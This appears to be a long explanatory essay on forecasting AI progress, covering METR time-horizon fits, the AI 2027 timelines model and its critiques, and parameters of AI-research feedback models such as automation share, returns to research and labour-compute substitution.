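In March 2026, METR removed a penalty on large values of β that its fitting software had included by mistake. The penalty had made every curve a little too shallow. This raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models, because a shallower curve falls to one half at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. On its own, a 20% cut delays an extrapolated date by a third of a doubling time, or one to two months.

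METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake and tries other reasonable modelling choices, most of which shorten the recent 50% time horizons. Different curve shapes shorten them by up to 35%. Leaving out the tasks METR has published cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

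Better results on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on trivial tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the predicted success rates on long tasks.

The task lengths are uncertain. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human times. The lengths of the tasks that look longest are probably overestimated on average, and correcting for this could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, although METR has little confidence in that figure.

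METR considers the selection of tasks a larger problem than any of these. It often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. A factor of two is one doubling, so this uncertainty alone moves an extrapolated date by three to seven months. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best horizons of 2025 were between one and four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks.

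Doubling the time horizon from 4 to 8 minutes may not represent the same amount of progress as doubling it from 4 to 8 hours, even though both cover the same distance on a logarithmic plot. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems could solve it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to length. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

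Nguyen and Fithian tested this by predicting results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit. Their models did better than a straight-line version of METR's model on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. Many of these systems date from 2023 and 2024, when the shorter windows begin. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if difficulty can level off for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, it could level off again, or rise more steeply, for tasks longer than any METR has.

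### Will each doubling come faster?

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential curve because it fits well with only two parameters, while a straight line and a hyperbola fit poorly. They rejected more flexible curves because 12 AI models are too few data points to estimate the extra parameters. They also noted that a curve that eventually levels off looks almost exponential at first. A forecaster who extends the trend beyond the data is therefore relying on a prior about its shape, even when presenting it as a fit.

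*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gave substantial weight to faster-than-exponential growth. Its timelines model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times faster and more cheaply than a person. The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each put about 40% on exponential growth and about 40% on growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

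If the first doubling takes T and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) ÷ α

As n grows, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T ÷ α. The horizon becomes infinite at that point. With α at 10%, the horizon after a time t is

starting horizon ÷ (1 − 0.1 × t ÷ T)^6.6

The model started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with central values of 4.5 months for T and 10% for α. With these values, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

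The authors gave several reasons to expect faster doublings. They argued that people find the step from one-day to two-day tasks harder than the step from one-month to two-month tasks, because the latter requires few additional skills. They also pointed to the faster growth since 2024 and argued that a superhuman AGI should have an infinite horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches.

Kwa and colleagues argue similarly that if AGI can complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80%, its 80% horizon is infinite by definition, so the long-run trend must at some point be faster than exponential. *AI 2027* was less certain. People also fail more often at longer tasks, so even a superhuman system's success rate could keep falling as tasks get longer. And even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, that doesn't show when growth becomes faster than exponential.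 Growth could remain exponential until the horizon reached a century.

### titotal's critique and the replies

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, makes the most detailed objections. He finds the arguments for faster doublings weak. Language models can learn short tasks from many worked examples and tutorials, but year-long projects have few, so long tasks might be harder for AI systems than the comparison with people suggests. The speedup since 2024 could be a temporary gain or a move to a faster exponential. Even if growth does accelerate, countless curves rise faster than an exponential, and none of the arguments gives a reason to choose the one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

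His other main objection is that today's horizon has almost no effect on the curve's forecast. With T at 4.5 months, a 15-minute horizon takes 34 months to reach a 2,000-hour working year, and a 15-second horizon, 60 times shorter, takes only 39. With a constant doubling time, the same change would lengthen the wait from 58 months to 85. When a Reddit user lowered the model's starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035.

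This test is harsher than it looks because it lowers the starting horizon but leaves the first doubling at 4.5 months. Doublings would be slower much further back on the same curve. The test does show that T and α determine nearly all of the result. Yet the original model fixed α at 10% and the starting horizon at 15 minutes in every simulation.

titotal also found that the model fitted the past poorly. After generating a horizon curve, the model speeds up its arrival to account for AI systems helping with AI research, so even its "exponential" version grows faster than exponentially. When he ran the central versions backwards, the one with shrinking doublings did not match METR's earlier data, and the "exponential" one was closer but still not a strong fit. On the model's scale, AI research ran at about 0.6 in 2022 and 1.1 in early 2025. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made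 algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

Curves that fit the same data closely can give very different forecasts. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's data, and both matched it closely. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same general point in its title.

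Lifland accepted some of the criticism. He agreed to drop an argument about the shrinking delay between finishing an AI model and releasing it, because titotal had shown that this would, if anything, make past growth slower. He also agreed that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not represent the model's simulations. His revised June 2025 model also put a distribution on α. But the authors defended publishing the model, saying that it was the least bad one available, opened their reasoning to criticism and gave others something to improve.

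Other readers disagreed about how much the poor fit mattered. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its writer had already run the model with the probability of accelerating growth set near zero, because the curve looked suspicious. Many curves can match the past closely, so a close match is weak support for any one of them. A poor match is more serious, because a forecaster who abandons the historical trend needs a reason to expect the break. The reasons offered here were mostly intuitions about how hard long tasks are.

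The AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, handles acceleration differently. The horizon depends on effective compute, and one parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. If the parameter is below 1, each doubling takes less additional progress than the last. If it is 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute, and a reader who tried that setting got a date of 2042 for an automated coder. Across the values the group considers, the date ranges from 2028 to 2049. No measurement determines this parameter, because it describes how difficulty changes among tasks much longer than METR's longest.

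### From 16 hours to a working year

The forecast depends on both the fitting window and the shape of the trend. Suppose the best 50% horizon was 16 hours at the start of May 2026, the month in which METR's plot ended, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR excludes horizons longer than 16 hours from its trend. A working year of 2,000 hours is 125 times longer, or about seven doublings (log₂(125) = 6.97). At 89 days per doubling, reaching it would take 620 days. If the first doubling takes 89 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, the formula gives 5.2 times the first doubling time, or 463 days.

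| First doubling | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Horizon becomes infinite on the shrinking curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2028 | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 131 days | October 2028 | March 2028 | December 2029 |
| 207 days | April 2030 | April 2029 | December 2031 |

If the doubling time is constant, the choice of window moves the date by more than two years. Acceleration brings the date forward by 5 to 12 months. It would matter more over a longer gap, because its effect builds up with each doubling.

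It would take a long time to tell from new data which curve is right. With a first doubling of 131 days, the horizon in May 2027 would be 110 hours if the doubling time stays constant and 137 hours if it shrinks. That difference is much smaller than METR's usual error of a factor of two. By May 2028 the horizons would be about 760 and 3,400 hours, which would be easy to tell apart if anyone had tasks that long, but METR's longest tasks take 30 hours.

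A forecaster therefore has to put weights on the curves and keep those weights for some time. Some weight should go to curves in which growth slows, since compute may grow more slowly after the late 2020s and the gains from new training methods may run out.

### What horizon counts as automation?

To get a date from the extended curve, a forecaster has to choose a threshold horizon. Kwa and colleagues used one working month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees often take about that long to learn enough to be useful. In the April 2025 *AI 2027* model, Jurkovic required an 80% horizon of 1.5 months for a superhuman coder, while Lifland required ten years to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks. Lifland's threshold is about 80 times Jurkovic's, a difference of a little over six doublings.

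The table applies several thresholds to the 16-hour example, with a first doubling of 131 days.

| Required horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | July 2027 | October 2027 | December 2027 |
| 1 year | March 2028 | October 2028 | September 2029 |
| 3 years | June 2028 | May 2029 | November 2030 |
| 10 years | September 2028 | January 2030 | April 2032 |

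If doublings get easier, the choice of threshold matters less, because the curve passes the longer horizons in quick succession. It then reaches the two forecasters' thresholds 14 months apart, compared with 27 months if the doubling time is constant and over four years if doublings get harder. A forecaster who is unsure of the curve's shape should therefore take more care in choosing a threshold when growth might slow down.

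Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, cut his required horizon from three years to one in the group's April 2026 update, which removes 1.6 doublings. In the example, this brings automation forward by seven months if the doubling time stays constant and by three months if it shrinks, even though the measured trend is unchanged.

Some evidence is relevant to choosing the threshold, but it doesn't determine a specific value. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. The average score was 3.2, and they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For each additional point, models succeeded about 8 percentage points less often than the task's length would predict. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the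 tidier ones, which suggests that models reach a given success rate later on messier tasks but improve at a similar pace. But none of the tasks scored above 8, so the results don't show whether this holds for work as messy as research.

The threshold also depends on whose completion times are used. When METR gave outside contractors some of its own programming jobs, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI systems' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. A 12-hour horizon might therefore correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for an experienced employee. To replace that employee, an AI system would need a horizon 5 to 18 times as long on METR's scale, which adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 10 to 18 months at 131 days per doubling.

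Requiring higher reliability adds a similar amount. If a job requires 80% success and the 80% horizon stays four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon takes 2 to 2.6 more doublings to reach the same length. With the tenfold gap METR measured for Opus 4.6, it takes 3.3 more. A forecaster who has already raised the threshold to allow for unreliable work shouldn't also switch to the 80% horizon, because that would count unreliability twice.

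## How are parameters set when nothing measures them directly?

Anyone who extends a trend in time horizons assumes that AI research will keep its past pace. AI systems now do some of that research, which could change the pace, so several forecasters model a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which in turn improves AI. The loop's strength depends largely on three parameters that nobody can measure directly: the share of research that AI automates, how much progress extra research effort produces, and how far labour can replace computing power.

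### The share of research that AI automates

Modellers usually assume an S-shaped curve. If E is effective compute and E½ is the level at which AI can do half of all research tasks, the automated share f follows

f ÷ (1 − f) = (E ÷ E½)^v

Thomas Kwa uses this curve in METR's February 2026 research note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, and puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. Effective compute must then rise between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to take automation from 50% to 73%. Kwa also assumes that people spend all their time on the tasks AI can't do, so automation multiplies their labour by 1 ÷ (1 − f). Each researcher therefore gets through twice as much work at 50% automation and a hundred times as much at 99%.

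The table shows how long it would take to reach 99% automation from January 2026 if effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year. That is Kwa's starting rate, which multiplies 2.6-fold growth from compute by 5-fold growth from algorithms.

| Share automated in January 2026 | 1/v = 1.5 | 1/v = 2.85 | 1/v = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 37.5% | 3.0 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
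| 50% | 2.7 years | 5.1 years | 7.5 years |

Varying the steepness of the curve across Kwa's range moves the date by five or six years, while varying the starting share across his range moves it by less than two. The starting share is also easier to study, because researchers can run randomised trials of AI tools, examine transcripts of coding agents, or ask laboratory staff how much faster the tools make them. They would have to repeat such studies over several years to estimate the steepness.

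Kwa expects rough measures of this speed-up to give much tighter ranges than time horizons do. A developer of the AI Futures Model replied with doubts, but both agreed that speed-up could plausibly become the better guide by the end of 2026.

The doubt is reasonable because a trial would have to be very precise to tell apart productivity figures that lead to very different dates. Suppose AI made researchers 1.6 times as productive at the start of 2026, which means f was 37.5%. If the figure a year earlier was 1.25, and the curve keeps the slope those two points imply, automation reaches 99% in late 2031. If the earlier figure was 1.11, the date is early 2029, and if it was 1.43, the date is 2041.

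A single curve may also be too simple. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses two parameters, one for how much research a unit of compute can do as technology improves and one for how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. Evidence that AI has become cheaper to run is relevant to the first parameter but is a weak guide to which tasks AI will take over next.

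### What extra research effort buys

To model returns to research, forecasters use a more general form of the equation behind Davidson's count of researcher-years, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is again the level of technology, I is the research input, and θ is a constant. As in the model of a compute slowdown, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of people working at once less than doubles the pace. The ratio r = λ ÷ β combines the two effects. When A and I both grow exponentially, the left side of the equation is constant, so the right side must be too, and that requires λ times the growth of I to equal β times the growth of A. Therefore

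r = growth of A ÷ growth of I

If AI does all the research, and better software means proportionally more AI labour, then I rises in proportion to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares ways to estimate r. The quickest is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. For the chess program Stockfish, efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of test games its developers ran, which the paper uses to measure research input, grew 23%, giving an r of 2.4. The paper also fits a version of Jones's equation with random shocks to all 255 data points, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing growth rates works well when both series grow exponentially or when λ is large, but the fitted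 λ for Stockfish was only 0.39. The first estimate is well above the dividing line of 1, while the second is slightly below it, though not by a statistically significant margin.

Most fields of software have no such record. Erdil and colleagues studied four of them, using a single overall rate of progress for each and the number of published authors as the research input. For each field, they started with a wide prior for r, with a 90% range of 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it on that one observation.

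| Field | r from dividing growth rates | Median r after the update | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

A single observation narrowed each range a great deal, but the ranges depend on the equation being right, which one data point can't test. They also depend on counting authors, and a field's progress may depend more on a few laboratories, or on faster computers for experiments, than on the number of people publishing papers.

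*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a later analysis by Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. It cautions that the data are limited and the modelling assumptions are stylised.

Past estimates of r also describe human researchers whose compute kept growing. Davidson and Houlden (2025) needed r for a future in which AI has fully automated AI research and compute stays fixed. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they started from the computer vision estimate and adjusted it five times.

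| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Post-training methods add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

They then spread r evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4 to 3.6. This gives a 58% chance that r exceeds 1, which is why they say progress would probably accelerate. Without the adjustment for post-training methods, the same chain of estimates would put r at about 0.8, and progress would probably slow. They describe that adjustment as a balance between faster-thinking models and possibly steep diminishing returns, and no measurement determines its size.

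### Can labour replace compute?

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. If AI supplies nearly unlimited labour, progress may still have to wait for chips. Economists describe this with a production function in which research effort, F, depends on compute, K, and labour, L:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The parameter γ is the weight on compute (K). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits research however much there is of the other.

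The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute doesn't, with γ at one half.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 900 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 13 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 240 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute and staff can replace each other, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If σ is high, a laboratory should shift strongly towards compute when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. They regressed the ratio of compute to staff on the ratio of wages to compute prices, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year, and got a σ of 2.58.

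They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models. These experiments get more expensive as the models grow. With training compute added to the regression, the same 27 observations gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This implies that labour can hardly replace compute at all, whereas the first specification implied that it could do so easily.

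Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their low estimate could be badly wrong because of an assumption about research compute. They had no direct data on it, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second regression, which pushes its coefficient towards 1, the value their model predicts when σ is 0.

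In their theory, when compute is fixed, whether better software can cause explosive growth depends on σ. If σ is below 1, explosive growth is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, it is possible even if ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible bottlenecks, including data, the compute that runs AI researchers, and human labour on tasks that AI agents can't do.

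### Eight parameters or 33

The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model use these same components. Kwa wrote his as a simpler alternative, in about 15 hours, and combines the pieces in one equation for software efficiency, S:

growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ set the returns to each. He describes his parameter values as educated guesses, taken from other timeline models and from asking around.

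| Input | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share of the returns, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β, how fast improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
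| Compute | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

Each uncertain input is drawn independently from its own triangular distribution, in which the probability rises in a straight line to a peak and then falls in a straight line to the other end of the range. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032 (the note gives late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another).

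Kwa then tested the model's sensitivity by fixing one parameter at a time and drawing the rest as before. High values of β and 1/v delayed the date most, and the other parameters had modest effects. Even with β at 0.9, the median was 2034, and 1/v had to exceed 3.6 for the median to reach 2036. Labour's share mattered little because labour and compute both grow fast in the model.

The result of such a test depends on the ranges it starts from, so a parameter can look unimportant simply because the modeller gave it a narrow range. If the triangular distribution for 1/v peaks in the middle, only 10% of draws exceed 3.6. A flat distribution over the same range would put 22% of draws above 3.6, and a wider range would put more.

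Kwa would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026, but says a backtest is "likely not feasible". AI automated very little research before 2025, so earlier data contain almost none of the effect the model describes.

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters by Kwa's count. The group grounds some of them in data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". In the model's simulations, AI first automates coding, then automates research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments), and finally improves itself without human help. To estimate how quickly AI gains research taste, the group looked at how fast AI systems had moved through the range of human ability on various other measures. This estimate relies on analogy, much like Davidson's reference classes.

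| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress so far | METR's time horizon | Growth of software efficiency |
| Full automation | AI eventually does all coding | AI approaches 100% of research but never gets there |
| Substitution between tasks | Slight (σ = 0.33) | None |
| Substitution between labour and compute | σ = 0.87 | σ = 1 |
| Research taste | Separate, with about six more parameters | Not modelled separately |

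Kwa left out time horizons mainly to avoid the doubling-difficulty parameter, which alone can shift the AI Futures Model's forecast by two decades. He intended most of his other simplifications to make the predicted progress slower.

Kwa's ranges imply that, near full automation, software progress would slow down in every draw if compute and the human workforce stopped growing. Under those conditions, 1 ÷ (1 − f) grows in proportion to S^v, so the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(αv − β). The exponent is always negative because αv is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3. Davidson and Houlden, who give acceleration about a 60% chance, assume that AI has replaced every researcher and that its labour grows in proportion to software, whereas in Kwa's model the remaining human tasks always hold research back. Drawing more samples from either model can't settle that disagreement, because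 it comes from assumptions the modellers made before sampling.

Changes to model structure also mattered more than data when the AI Futures Project revised its forecast. With median parameters, its model for *AI 2027* forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, and its new model forecasts one in December 2031. The group attributes only about one year of this five-year difference to updated parameter estimates. It attributes about two years to modeling a smaller effect from early automation, partly because the old model ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff added about one year, and including compute for experiments added about another.

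### Asking people and choosing defaults

When no data exist for a parameter, modellers ask people to estimate it. Davidson and Houlden wanted to know how much faster software would improve once AI could replace each researcher at a laboratory with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. When asked directly about total AI progress, five AI researchers gave answers from 2-fold to 20-fold, with a geometric mean of 5. When the same people estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the mean was 14, nearly three times as high. Davidson and Houlden convert these means to 10-fold and 28-fold for software alone.

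They also drew on interviews about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of the compute, which implied a 21-fold speed-up. A Cobb-Douglas calculation gave 15, the product of two terms. The 30-fold gain in speed raised to the power 0.5 is 5.5, and the 30-fold gain in numbers raised to the power 0.3 is 2.8. The second exponent is lower because parallel workers get in each other's way. They chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8. The median is below all four estimates, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements. It also follows from how they built the distribution, since 8 is the midpoint between 2 and 32 on a logarithmic scale.

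Their last main parameter is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They assume that the first AI able to automate research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train and that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, which they widen to a range of 2 to 6. Then they list ways to learn more efficiently than a brain, such as better data and freedom from the brain's physical constraints. They estimate that these add 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but cut the top to 10 in case they counted some gains twice. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. They admit that this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and call it a massive remaining uncertainty.

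With these inputs, the model gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone compress three years of AI progress into one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance of the same threefold pace, stated as six years of progress within two. AI forecasting experts gave it a median chance of 20% in the next few years, and superforecasters gave it 8%. Forecasters raised their estimate to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Davidson and Houlden's figure assumes far more capable AI than that, so it doesn't contradict these estimates, but the chance depends heavily on how capable the AI is assumed to be.

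Epoch AI's *GATE* offers presets for parameters that nothing measures directly, and its documentation gives plausible ranges and a justification for each preset. Users can accept the judgments behind the presets or change the values for the returns to research, the limits of hardware efficiency, the compute needed for full automation, and how well AI and human work substitute for each other. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's default approach to the compute requirement follows biological anchors, and the median parameters give AGI in 2034.

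GATE calculates one important input, AI investment, rather than taking it from a forecast. It assumes that a planner invests whatever amount maximises the long-run value of consumption. This keeps spending consistent with the benefits of automation elsewhere in the model, but it replaces a guess about budgets with an assumption about who sets them and how much they know. An optional extension makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation needs, and lets them learn from results as they arrive.

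### Three hazards

Sometimes the data do not change a prior at all. Suppose a laboratory's compute and labour both start at 1 and double every year. The production function then gives a research effort of 1, 2, 4 and so on, whatever the value of σ. A forecaster who began with equal probabilities on σ values of 0.5, 1 and 2 will still consider them equally likely after any number of years. If AI then multiplies labour by 900, research effort rises 2-fold, 30-fold or 240-fold, depending on σ. That range comes entirely from the prior, even though the model fitted every year perfectly. Comparing each parameter's distribution before and after fitting shows how much the data changed it. In Erdil and colleagues' work on SAT solvers, for example, the top of the 90% range for λ only moved from 12.7 to 11.3.

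Different parameter values can also fit the same data equally well. If research input grows 20% a year and technology 30%, then r, the ratio λ/β, is 1.5, and λ = 0.3 with β = 0.2 fits the record as well as λ = 0.9 with β = 0.6. But if AI multiplied research input by ten overnight, progress would immediately become 2 times as fast with the lower values and 8 times as fast with the higher ones. In statistical terms, such data identify the ratio but not the separate parameters.

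American productivity figures come close to this case. Research input and productivity had a correlation of 0.974, which by Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb makes 67 years of data about as useful as 3 years for estimating λ and β separately. The best fit put λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so the data could not rule out that research input had no effect on productivity.

Sampling parameters independently creates a further problem, because it can make the final range too narrow or too wide. Suppose two factors multiply together and each is uncertain by 0.5 orders of magnitude, as a standard deviation. The variance of the product is

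0.5² + 0.5² + 2 × ρ × 0.5 × 0.5

where ρ is their correlation. If they are independent, the standard deviation is 0.71. If they are fully correlated it is 1.0, and the 80% range extends by a factor of 19 in each direction instead of 8. Correlation can arise simply because a forecaster calculated both factors from the same uncertain figure, such as the growth in research staff.

Positive correlation has the opposite effect on a ratio, narrowing its range. In Erdil and colleagues' computer vision results, the 90% ranges for λ and β each span a factor of about 20. Drawing the two independently would make the range for their ratio, r, span a factor of roughly 66, but the actual range spans a factor of 3 because the data make the estimates of λ and β positively correlated. Davidson and Houlden avoid this problem by sampling r directly, along with a parameter for how well research runs in parallel,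 and calculating β from the two. They say they chose this approach because their best evidence is about r.

The AI Futures Project sets some correlations by hand, such as the one between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. Research taste alone makes progress accelerate at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model in 17% of all the group's simulations, and in 35% of those that produce a superhuman coder in 2027. The difference comes partly from parameters that affect both outcomes and partly from the correlations the group specified.

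Correlation also limits what one-at-a-time sensitivity tests can show, because changing one parameter alone can produce a combination that nobody believes. Kokotajlo tried a purely exponential time-horizon trend in the AI Futures Model, which delayed the forecast for fully automated coding by five years, to 2034. He was unsure whether he should have kept the other parameters fixed, since someone who believes in an exponential trend would also interpret the horizons differently and might require a different horizon for automation.

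### Detailed models against simple ones

In its reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project defends detailed models partly on the grounds that readers can replace guesses they dislike and add new data when it arrives. Detailed models can also include factors that a trend line can't, such as a slowdown in hiring or a shortage of compute for experiments. Kwa accepts that complex models can be more accurate, but objects that they are harder to understand, more sensitive to modelling choices and more prone to overfitting (matching chance patterns in past data). The bug in the *AI 2027* model supports his objection, since mistakes are easier to miss in a large model.

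Kwa takes the two models' similar dates as a sign that the AI Futures Model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement is weaker evidence that the dates are right, because he based his model on the AI Futures Model, approximated its compute forecast after 2030, and took some of his guesses from earlier timeline models. An error in that shared material would affect both dates.

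A model can have fewer parameters and still make as many assumptions. Kwa's model fixes σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at 1 and leaves out research taste, so its range of dates doesn't include the uncertainty about either. The AI Futures Model includes more of that uncertainty, but it relies on many more guessed numbers.

A simple model is most useful for finding out which guesses most affect the forecast, as Kwa's does for β and the slowness of automation. A detailed model's extra parameters are justified when there is evidence to set them, or when a forecaster needs to know what a specific change, such as a cut in compute growth, would do. Repeated measurements of how much AI speeds up real research would improve both models' estimates of the feedback from AI to AI research more than further refinement of either model would.

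## How are conflicting priors and models combined?

Different forecasting methods can give different answers. As of the end of 2020, Davidson's count of calendar years gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 and his count of compute gave 15%, while biological anchors gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI. Using only one of these methods would hide a forecaster's doubt about which is right. To reflect that doubt, the forecaster can weight the methods by a formal rule or adjust one of them by judgment.

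### A prior over priors

In Bayesian terms, the choice of model is one more unknown. The forecaster gives each model a starting weight, then multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to what has happened since. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to one:

new weight of model i = wᵢLᵢ ÷ (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …)

Here wᵢ is the starting weight of model i, and Lᵢ is the probability that model i assigned to the observed events. Statisticians call the distribution over models a hyperprior.

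Suppose two models start with equal weights, and the first gave a 90% chance of no AGI by now while the second gave 30%. Multiplying each weight by that model's probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, so the new weights are 75% and 25%. If the first model gives AGI a 5% chance in the next decade and the second gives it 25%, the combined forecast is 10%, compared with 15% under the original equal weights.

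Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, and possibly a mistake, but he changed his mind after working through an example with a button. On one theory, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and on the other the button never makes one. Someone who keeps half their weight on each theory gives every press a 25% chance, which implies a 58% chance of hearing a sound within three presses. This contradicts their 50% confidence that the button can't make a sound. Updating the weights after each silent press lowers the chance for the next press from 25% to 17% and then 10%, which gives a consistent 44% chance of hearing a sound within three presses.

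### Davidson's combined estimate

Davidson's central estimate puts initial weights of 30% on counting calendar years, 30% on researcher-years, 30% on compute, and 10% on AGI being impossible. The table shows a simplified version that starts every count in 1956 and uses a first-trial probability of 1/300 per calendar year. The compute row averages his slow-growth and fast-growth cases.

| Rule | Starting weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by the end of 2020 | Updated weight | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
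|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 34% | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| Compute | 30% | 61% | 25% | 10% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 14% | 0% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 6.1%, compared with 6.7% if the weights had stayed at their starting values. Davidson's own figure is 7.5%, which he rounds to 8%. It is higher because he also gives 15% weight to starting the count in 2000, and because some of his compute estimates include few failures. His mixture gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2100.

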